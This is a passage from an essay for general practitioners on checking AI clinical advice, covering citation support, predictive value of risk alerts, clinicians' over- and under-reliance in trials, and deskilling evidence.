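A second chatbot is not a much better check, because different models can have the same gaps. *Battle of the Bots* put 126 questions about bone and joint infections to 15 AI tools, and all or most of the tools got certain questions wrong. When asked about risk factors for infection after a fracture, most picked familiar conditions such as diabetes and missed smoking, which the guideline named.

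### When a real citation does not support the answer

LLMs have a reputation for inventing references, and they still get details wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found every bibliographic detail correct in only 49.34% of citations. Even a genuine, accurate reference may not support the sentence it is cited for. A working link shows only that the source exists. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates that question from whether the source supports the specific claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

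The mismatch can arise because a tool that searches for sources retrieves passages that resemble the question, and the LLM then writes its own sentences around them. The LLM may add a detail that the passage lacks, or apply a finding to patients the study did not include. It may also misrepresent the kind of statement it is citing. In *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations*, a test on knee injuries, Gemini cited a paper's hypothesis as a finding, though 23 of its 25 citations were sound.

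Other tests have found far more mismatches. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven LLMs in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* and found that 50 to 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set newer models a stricter task. They asked 14 models 222 questions answerable from four US guidelines and required a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Most models attached genuine quotations to more than 90% of their claims, but even for the best models, the quotations fully supported only 72 to 78% of claims. For Claude Opus 5, the figure was 37.1%, although 98.0% of its claims had a genuine quotation.

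Most of the remaining claims had partial support, and when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The guideline usually did support the claim, but a reader could not tell from the quotation on the screen.

A hurried GP sees a respected journal or guideline in the reference and stops checking. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, some physicians checked how reliable a source was, which gave them a sense of security, but a reliable source may not contain the claim. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians' belief that a citation supported an answer predicted whether they deferred to that answer.

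Testing one citation should take under a minute:

1. Open the link. If it fails, or leads only to a home page, treat the claim as having no source.
2. Search the page for the drug, number or condition in the claim.
3. Read the sentence that comes up and the ones on either side. Do they concern the same kind of patient, the same dose and the same outcome? Are they a finding or a recommendation, or only background?
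4. Look at the date and the country.

The minute is an estimate, and the method doesn't work if the source is behind a paywall. A GP who has not found the claim within about a minute does better to check the guideline. Asking the chatbot afterwards where an answer came from is of little use. In the knee study, ChatGPT replied that it had no lasting memory of the sources it had used.

Suppose the plan for the woman with COPD cites a British diabetes guideline. A GP who searches the guideline for "metformin" finds that it is a standard treatment, and that doctors should review the dose if a patient's eGFR, an estimate of kidney function from a blood test, falls below 45. The woman's eGFR is 52, so this rule does not forbid a higher dose. The citation is also real, so a GP who checked nothing else would accept the advice.

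### Fit the advice to the patient, decide and record why

The advice is still wrong for her, because she has already had trouble with metformin. A hurried GP may stop checking once the tool agrees with the guideline, but a guideline describes what suits most people with a condition, and the treatment may not suit this patient. It is more useful to ask how she differs from most people with the condition, including her other illnesses, her past reactions, what she can manage at home and what she wants. In the example from Sturmberg and Martin, conversation brought out a bereavement, caring duties and difficulty with transport, information the AI system didn't have. The GP and patient kept the metformin and planned around those circumstances.

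A GP in a hurry who disagrees with the tool either gives way because its answer sounds more certain than she feels, and risks acting on wrong advice, or sticks with her first idea, and risks ignoring correct advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that on average the predictions did not improve their performance. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information, although both rested largely on the same image. A GP makes the same mistake if she and a chatbot both rely on one hospital letter and she counts their agreement as two independent opinions.

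*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a keynote by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors. He said that collaboration worked best when the clinician was uncertain and the AI confident, and that uncertain AI advice made performance worse. This may not apply to chatbots, which, as Rughani warns, sound confident when they should not be. It is probably safer for the GP to check whether they or the AI have information that the other lacks. If that does not settle the matter, the GP can get new information by examining the patient again, repeating a test or phoning a specialist.

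Finally, she writes a line in the record, such as "AI plan: raise metformin. Not done, poorly tolerated before." If she only clicks "accept" or "dismiss", a colleague who reads the record later cannot tell whether she weighed the advice or never read it, and the practice learns nothing about the tool.

Clinicians' later agreement with the AI is easier to interpret if they also record their first view before seeing its output. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They had already seen the list, so the figure does not show how often the AI was right and how often the list just influenced their choice.

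### Work out what a risk alert means

A GP can't check a risk alert by looking up a statement, so she needs the tool's positive predictive value, which is low where the disease is rare, as the bowel cancer example showed. A tool could realistically have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sánchez cites a program that detected diabetic eye disease with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

| Per 1,000 patients | General practice, 10 have the disease | Hospital clinic, 200 have the disease |
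|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 180 |
| False alerts | 99 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 108, or 8% | 180 of 260, or 69% |
| Cases with no alert | 1 | 20 |

Both columns describe the same tool used on different patients. A supplier that tested it in the hospital clinic could truthfully report that 69% of its alerts are correct, but a GP who expected the same percentage in general practice would be badly misled. Before buying such a tool, a practice should ask how common the disease was among the test patients, then redo the calculation using how common it is among its own.

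Even the result of the new sum may be too high. Hospital patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so sensitivity may be lower among people who see a GP in the first week of symptoms. If the software was trained on data from hospital patients, a percentage score such as "20% risk" may also be far too high for someone on a GP's list.

The GP can adapt the calculation to one patient by using odds. She divides the share of ill patients who get an alert (90%) by the share of healthy patients who get one (10%), which gives nine, so an alert multiplies the odds of disease by nine. For an average patient in the general practice column, the odds rise from 10 to 990 to 90 to 990, or 1 to 11, which is the same 8%. If the GP had already put the risk at one in five, or odds of 1 to 4, the alert raises the odds to 9 to 4, a risk of 69%. This works only if her suspicion rests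 on something the score leaves out. If she was worried about weight loss and the score already includes it, she has counted it twice.

An alert with an 8% chance of being right can still justify an urgent referral. English guidance on suspected cancer recommends urgent referral for many symptoms that carry a risk of about 3%. A clinician in a hurry may be tempted to dismiss the alert because most alerts are false, or to treat it as a diagnosis, and both would be mistakes. The right response depends largely on what the next step would put the patient through. A blood test for all 108 people is easy to defend, but an invasive procedure for all of them may not be.

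The absence of an alert is weaker evidence against the disease than it looks. In the general practice column, only 1 of the 892 patients without an alert has the disease, mainly because the disease was rare to begin with. The tool still misses one in ten of those who have it, so a GP with good reason to suspect the disease should not rule it out just because there is no alert.

### Faults that single cases do not reveal

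These calculations assume that the published sensitivity and specificity hold for the clinician's patients, but she cannot tell from her own cases whether they do. Two older American tools show why.

The Epic Sepsis Model, part of Epic's hospital record software, warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. This measure is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so guessing would give 0.5. At the alert threshold tested, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

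As Sánchez notes, routine use had not revealed the failure. Doctors on the ward expect some false alarms. When a patient with sepsis gets no alert, a doctor or nurse eventually recognises the illness, and nobody counts the case as a miss by the model. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of scores with the patients' outcomes. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and, as the news site STAT reported, advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

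The other tool selected patients for extra help with complex illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that it predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the tool gave Black patients lower scores. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

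A doctor looking at one Black patient's middling score would have had no reason to doubt it, and it may have been an accurate forecast of cost. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. A buyer could have asked what the original score predicted and learned, without any data, that it was cost.

LLMs raise the same concern. Sturmberg and Martin cite evidence that chatbots give different recommendations for identical cases depending on the patient's race, ethnicity, gender or financial status. A GP couldn't reliably check for this by changing the ethnicity in one question and asking again, because Everett and colleagues found that the AI could give different assessments of the same case. She would need to test many cases many times, which is a job for researchers or a large health organisation.

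### Do explanations help the person checking?

Many tools show reasons with their output, such as the factors behind a risk score, a highlighted area on a scan or a paragraph of reasoning. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites interviews by Hassan and colleagues in which clinical professionals considered explanations essential to trust, particularly when they disagreed with the AI. The hope is that clinicians who see the reasons will notice bad ones.

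In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarise experiments with discouraging results. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, diagnostic accuracy fell, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations themselves contained errors. Turpin and colleagues showed that an LLM's written reasoning can justify an answer after the fact and leave out the information that led to it. A GP may therefore find the reasoning logical but learn nothing about how the model reached its answer.

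Explanations that give the clinician something to look up are more promising. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits advice into separate claims and links each to a guideline. The paper cites a randomised comparison in which this format was associated with much higher clinician trust than traditional explanations. Being able to verify advice may be a good reason to trust it, but trust could rise just as much if nobody opened the links. Zhang and colleagues also showed that quotations often don't fully support the claims beside them.

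Explanations probably help most when the input data are wrong. If an alert lists "current smoker" among its reasons and the patient has never smoked, or cites a blood result from two years ago, the GP can discount it at once. Explanations would not have helped with the cost-based tool, which had correct input but was designed to predict the wrong outcome. Until trials show that explanations lead clinicians to reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice, a GP is safest treating an explanation as a list of facts to check.

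## How often clinicians follow wrong advice and reject right advice

A citation or an explanation helps a clinician only if it makes her better at telling right advice from wrong. To test this, researchers have to count both how often she follows wrong advice and how often she rejects right advice, because she could avoid the first mistake by ignoring the AI and the second by accepting everything it suggests.

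### The two reliance rates

Researchers measure reliance by asking a clinician to answer a case alone, then showing her the AI's answer and letting her change her own. They look at the cases where only one of the two initial answers was right, because her response to the AI's answer determines whether her final answer is correct.

The correction rate is the share of a clinician's errors that she corrects when the AI's advice is right. If she was wrong in 20 cases where the AI was right, and switched to the right answer in 15 of them, her correction rate is 75%. The other five cases are under-reliance. The resistance rate is the share of her correct judgements that she keeps when the AI's advice is wrong. If she was right in ten such cases and kept her answer in six, her resistance rate is 60%, and the other four cases are over-reliance. Both measures come from a framework by Schemmer and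 colleagues, who call them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, respectively.

A doctor who judged AI advice perfectly would follow 100% of the right advice and reject 100% of the wrong advice. A doctor who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and the scores are reversed for one who never looks at its advice.

A practice can't tell from its software logs how often its doctors follow wrong advice or reject right advice. The logs record how often doctors accept a suggestion, but not what they thought beforehand or which answer was right.

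### Both rates in one experiment

Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured how often clinicians follow wrong advice and reject right advice in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a preprint from August 2026. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then uses an LLM called Llama-4 Scout to write answers with links to the passages it used. The team chose this LLM partly because a clinic can run it on its own computers, but it is weaker than the best commercial models. On a separate set of open-ended questions from recent case reports, CORA scored 62.2% with Llama 4 and 80.5% with GPT-5.

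Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, marked whether each source supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own. Accuracy across the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA.

| | All such decisions | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
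|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians therefore left about a third of their errors uncorrected (61) when CORA showed the right answer, and gave up about a third of their right answers (17) when CORA contradicted them. They weren't deferring blindly, which would have produced a correction rate near 100% and a resistance rate near zero.

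The citations greatly affected both rates. Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer nearly always rejected it, but when a source seemed to support it, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. No passage can really have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think that these sources covered the right disease or drug but lacked the fact that would have settled the question, and that the physicians didn't reliably notice. Chatbots often produce such references, as the citation tests in the previous section showed.

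The 34.8% is based on 23 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Also, after seeing the answer, the physicians judged for themselves how well the citations supported it, rather than being randomly assigned good or bad citations. A physician who already found a wrong answer convincing may have rated its sources too favorably. Her rating would then be a result of doubting her own answer rather than the cause of that doubt. An experiment that varied the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately could settle this.

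The study also had no group that reconsidered their answers without CORA, so some of the 11.8-point gain may come from the second look itself. The participants were specialists answering exam questions in their own field. GPs would probably get more of the same questions wrong at first, so they would have more errors to correct and fewer right answers to lose by following wrong advice.

### Other measurements of reliance

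The best-known earlier figures on wrong advice come from radiology. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic, because the AI was fictitious and made far more errors than a product in use would.

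Experience may completely protect some readers from false AI findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the very experienced readers' share stayed at 63.3%. Each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans. A GP is also hard to place on this scale, because she may have spent 20 years in general practice and still have seen only two cases of the disease in question.

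Doctors can over-rely on people too. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used the setting closest to general practice. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. In some consultations, a tool based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The physicians' top three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the tool and 62.3% of the time without it.

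The researchers also ran the tool during the unassisted consultations, hidden from the physicians. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who couldn't. So much of what looks like over-reliance in such a study is physicians and the tool making the same mistake independently, and seeing the suggestion adds about 17 percentage points. There were so few consultations that even this difference could be due to chance. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the tool.

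The evidence on how often doctors reject right advice is better. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, on difficult written kidney cases. The 53 doctors in the AI group answered, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer. They gave 178 wrong answers where GPT-5 was right and corrected 85 of them (47.8%), so they rejected the right diagnosis slightly more often than they accepted it.

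In the same trial, only 1 of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to be all the answers the group got right at first, including those where GPT-5 agreed, so 68 of 69 (nearly 99%) is probably not the rate at which the group resisted wrong advice. That rate should count only the initially right answers that GPT-5 contradicted.

The AI group's first answers were also right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group that worked without AI. Some doctors may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. If so, the correction rate includes errors they wouldn't have made without AI.

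### The Kenyan primary care trial

In all of those experiments, the doctors' choices had no consequences for a patient. The most informative study for real primary care is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). It was a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, all run by the private company Penda Health. The clinicians were clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

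The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use their usual electronic record with or without a tool called AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The tool ran on the May 2025 version of GPT-4o. It automatically analysed whatever the officer typed and showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. The officer could read its advice, copy parts of it into the record or ignore it.

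The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure in the AI group, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a difference.

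The raw percentages lean slightly against the AI, but the adjusted result leans towards it. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, so the two groups drew their patients from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The adjustment is appropriate, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. The data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the AI to one more.

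The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was a lot to expect. Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better without much treatment. Better reasoning may therefore change few outcomes. According to the same article, detecting a modest effect on hospitalisation or death could take more than 100,000 patients.

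A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the AI group had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Since officers could copy the AI's wording into the record, better notes don't prove that the officers reasoned better. The researchers found no clear difference in particular decisions, such as the correct use of antibiotics for fever or new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the LLM cost.

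### What the red alerts say about under-reliance

The experts also examined 1,000 of the tool's outputs that came with a red light. They rated about 92% as definitely (49.4%) or mostly (42.4%) safe and appropriate, 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% as unsafe and inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

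These figures point to under-reliance on a large scale. Of the 1,000 outputs, 918 were at least mostly safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 195 of the 1,000. In at least 723 cases, therefore, an officer had acceptable advice and did not fully act on it. Hostility to the tool doesn't obviously explain this. In a separate evaluation in the same clinics, cited by Agweyu and colleagues, officers described the tool as an aid that made them more thorough and left them in charge.

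But officers wrongly ignored fewer than 71.6% of red alerts. They ignored only 232 outputs altogether, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from officers who had followed some or all of the advice. An output could contain several recommendations, and an officer might change the drug but skip the blood test. The panel seems to have counted many such compromises as unjustified. Some officers may have had a good reason that they didn't record, such as a patient being unable to pay for the test.

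Readers also can't calculate a correction rate from these numbers. A red light meant that the LLM had flagged the officer's entry as wrong or harmful, so the sample consists of disagreements, but the study doesn't report how often the officer was right. "Safe and appropriate" is also a lower standard than "correct and necessary". And the sample contains no green lights, so it misses cases where an officer prescribed the wrong drug, the tool showed green, and the officer could have over-relied on it.

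It is also unclear whether ignoring the alerts harmed anyone. Agweyu and colleagues note that nobody rewarded or required use of the tool, and that uneven engagement may have weakened its effect on patients. The tool may have failed to reduce treatment failure because officers didn't follow good advice, or most patients might have recovered at the same rate even if officers had followed all of it. The trial can't distinguish these explanations.

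A British GP has longer training than a clinical officer and might need the advice less. Richard Riley, the trial's senior statistician, says in the University of Birmingham article that researchers still need to test whether the findings apply in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

### Does the clinician's check make the result worse?

If a model is right more often than the doctor who checks it, she will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one when she overrules it, unless she is unusually good at choosing when to do so. On this view, a check meant to protect patients harms them, and the doctor should either defer to the model or step aside.

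Much of the support for this argument came from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial that randomly assigned 50 US physicians in late 2023 to solve up to six written cases with either ordinary resources such as Google or those resources plus GPT-4. Only one of the 50 was a family physician. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, scored 92%.

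Some of that gap may have come from the prompt, as the physicians hadn't been trained to use the chatbot. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because it gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which LLMs readily do at length. The trial didn't measure why the physicians failed to benefit.

Later trials have mostly found that AI helps doctors, but not enough for them to outperform the AI alone. Bokov and colleagues describe a second trial by Goh's team, in which physicians with GPT-4 managed cases better than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. The Everett trial produced the same ranking. Bokov and colleagues also report that meta-analyses from 2026 found an average benefit for doctors on several measures of diagnosis, although the results varied widely and the risk of publication bias was substantial.

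| Study | Model | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The scores are not comparable between rows because the tasks differed. Vendors have since released stronger models than any of these, so the scores in the last column would probably be higher today. The scores in the column before it might not rise as much. Bentegeac and colleagues used the strongest of the three models, and doctors in their study still left more than half of their correctable errors uncorrected.

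The last figure in the table comes from the counts in the CORA study. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so a physician who copied every answer would have scored 87.5%. Compared with copying, the physicians gained 31 right answers by rejecting wrong advice, but lost 61 by keeping a wrong answer when CORA's advice was right, and another six by abandoning a right answer that matched CORA's. They therefore got 608 decisions right, or 82.6%.

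On those questions, copying CORA's answers would have worked better than checking them. But the physicians were sometimes right when CORA was wrong. In 692 of the 736 decisions, at least one of the two was right, so a physician who always knew which answer to believe would have scored 94.0%. The physicians had the knowledge to outperform CORA but could not tell reliably enough when to use it.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues more generally that a human check adds safety only if the clinician and the model fail on different cases. In the CORA study, both were wrong in 44 decisions (6%), which leaves plenty of room for a check to help. The Spanish simulation is less encouraging, since physicians often made the same wrong diagnosis as the tool without having seen its answer. If the doctor and the model often fail on the same cases, neither training nor a better screen will make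 the doctor a good safeguard, because she would have made the same mistakes alone.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of having clinicians check AI outputs say that written cases leave out most of what a clinician contributes, because somebody has already taken the history, examined the patient and decided which findings to include. Goh and colleagues give this as a reason not to conclude from their trial that LLMs should diagnose without a physician's oversight. Bentegeac and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' review of 4,609 studies, in which LLMs beat human comparators in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

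This is a strong reply for now, but it supports less than its defenders often want. If the GP knows that the patient's son manages the tablets badly, she can tell the model, and the model may then draw a better conclusion than she would. Someone has to supply the missing facts, but it doesn't follow that the same person should decide what to conclude from them. The reply will also weaken if tools can listen to consultations and read whole records, though they will still miss anything nobody said or wrote down.

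Another reply is that average scores treat all errors alike, even though one missed case of meningitis can kill a patient who would have survived ten clumsy treatment plans. A doctor who introduces several small errors but prevents one death has made care safer, even though her score has fallen. In the Kenyan review, 11 of 1,000 red-alert outputs were both unsafe and inappropriate, and nobody would want those to reach patients unread. But this reply lacks evidence that doctors catch dangerous errors more reliably than trivial ones. The CORA study counted every wrong answer equally, so its 64.6% resistance rate could be higher or lower for fatal errors.

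A patient who is harmed needs someone who can explain the decision and answer for it, and at present that person is the clinician. Sánchez warns that clinicians may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. He cites an opinion article by Daniel Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the English health service, has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor.

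A clinician must sign because she is responsible, but her signature doesn't make the check effective. Sánchez observes that someone can satisfy a rule requiring a "human in the loop" by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. If clinicians can't judge an output, holding them liable for it lets patients sue but gives them little extra protection.

No trial described here had a model treat real patients alone, so these trials can't settle the dispute for general practice. They suggest that the value of a doctor's check depends on what the doctor can check the output against. Sánchez contrasts diagnosis with breast screening. In MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and decide. Checking an open-ended diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one,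 so a doctor who would have got the diagnosis wrong alone has little basis for judging the AI's answer. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis, and MASAI didn't test the AI without a radiologist.

If he is right, a GP helps most when she can check the output against a reliable source, such as the formulary for a dose, and least when she rejects a diagnosis only because it sounds wrong to her.

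### Why errors become harder to catch as they become rarer

As a tool improves, a doctor who disagrees with it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a GP working alone is right in 80% of cases, her tool is right in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 cases, only the tool is right in 180 and only the GP is right in 80. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the GP 31% of the time. If a new version of the tool is right in 99% of cases, those numbers become 198 and 8, and the GP's share falls to 4%.

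Just as a GP may learn to dismiss cancer alerts that are mostly false, she may learn to dismiss her own doubts about the AI's advice. But the eight cases in which she should have insisted may feel no different from the other 198. In the CORA study, the model was right 87.5% of the time. When either the physician or the model was right but not both, the physician was right in 48 of 219 decisions (22%).

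A GP also gets less practice at spotting errors when the tool is more accurate. If she checks 20 outputs a day, she will see two errors a day when one output in ten is wrong, but only one a week when one in a hundred is. She may then read hundreds of correct outputs between errors, often at the end of a clinic, and her attention is likely to drift. She also has few chances to learn what the tool's errors look like.

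The errors that remain may also be harder to notice. Developers probably remove the absurd ones first, since those are the easiest to spot. A doctor who used to catch drugs that don't exist may now have to catch a dose that would be correct for a different kind of patient, with a genuine guideline cited in support. Chanda and colleagues similarly conclude from their citation results that a system can improve average accuracy while making its remaining errors harder to catch.

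Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that suggests how much less vigilant AI can make clinicians. Ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. In general practice, the equivalent of a missing prompt would be a prescribing screen that shows no warning, or one of the green lights in Nairobi.

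That study was small and included far more AI errors than a real clinic would. Such experiments nearly always do, because researchers need enough errors to count. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their test suggestions wrong, and CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions. Cancers are also more common than in practice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half the mammograms came from women with cancer, while the detection rate in the control group of the Swedish trial was 5 per 1,000. People who see errors or cancers this often have good reason to stay alert, so these experiments may overstate how often a GP would resist wrong advice from a tool that is wrong once a week. None of them tested this by varying the AI's error rate.

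A doctor who catches fewer errors may still have safer patients if the tool is more accurate. If one output in ten is wrong and she catches 65% of the errors, she misses 35 per 1,000 outputs. If one in a hundred is wrong, she misses at most ten, even if she checks nothing. But her checking can then stop at most ten errors per 1,000 outputs, down from 65, and a careful check of each output takes as long as before. A practice with a very accurate tool would therefore do better to spend its checking time on the outputs that could seriously hurt someone than to ask doctors to check every output equally carefully.

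## How the skill of appraisal can be lost or never learned

Even a practice that checks only its riskiest AI outputs needs clinicians who can recognise a dangerous one. Many doctors worry that years of using AI will weaken that ability, and that trainees who use AI from the start will never develop it. The theory behind this worry is plausible, but researchers have tested only parts of it, mostly outside general practice.

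### The proposed mechanism

Suppose a GP starts asking a chatbot for the possible causes whenever a patient complains of dizziness. She could lose the ability to check its answers in these steps:

| Step | What happens to the GP | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The tool does the task | She reads the chatbot's list of causes instead of making her own | Surveys confirm that some GPs use AI this way |
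| She practises less | She rarely has to think of causes herself | No direct measurement in general practice |
| She gets less feedback | When a heart monitor later shows an abnormal rhythm, she has no guess of her own to compare it with | No direct measurement in general practice |
| Her unaided performance falls | Without the chatbot, she no longer thinks of the heart | Three studies of colonoscopy, with conflicting results |
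| She misses the tool's errors | The chatbot leaves out heart rhythm and she doesn't notice | Indirect, from comparing novices with experts |

Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, writes that deskilling is usually explained by a loss of opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation. He cites Heudel and colleagues, who add that the doctor's job shifts from doing the task to monitoring a machine that does it.

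The indirect evidence for the last step includes the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers far more than very experienced ones. But the inexperienced readers had never had an expert's skill, and an expert who is out of practice may still resist wrong advice better than a beginner.

None of these steps is inevitable. A GP who makes her own list of possible diagnoses before opening the chatbot still gets the practice. She may even get more feedback than before. GPs often never learn what was wrong with a patient who recovered or went elsewhere, but a tool can comment on her plan immediately.

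### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that unaided performance falls comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better protection against bowel cancer. AI software can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

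Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software ran on some days and not on others, so the endoscopists still did some examinations without it. The researchers analysed 1,443 examinations done without AI, 795 from roughly the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. They averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

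The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result, and the rate fell at all four centres.

### Did the endoscopists get worse?

The mix of patients may have changed instead. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. If people from the waiting lists were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the endoscopists looked just as carefully. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust only for recorded differences, and they didn't know the reason for the examination for 37% of the patients.

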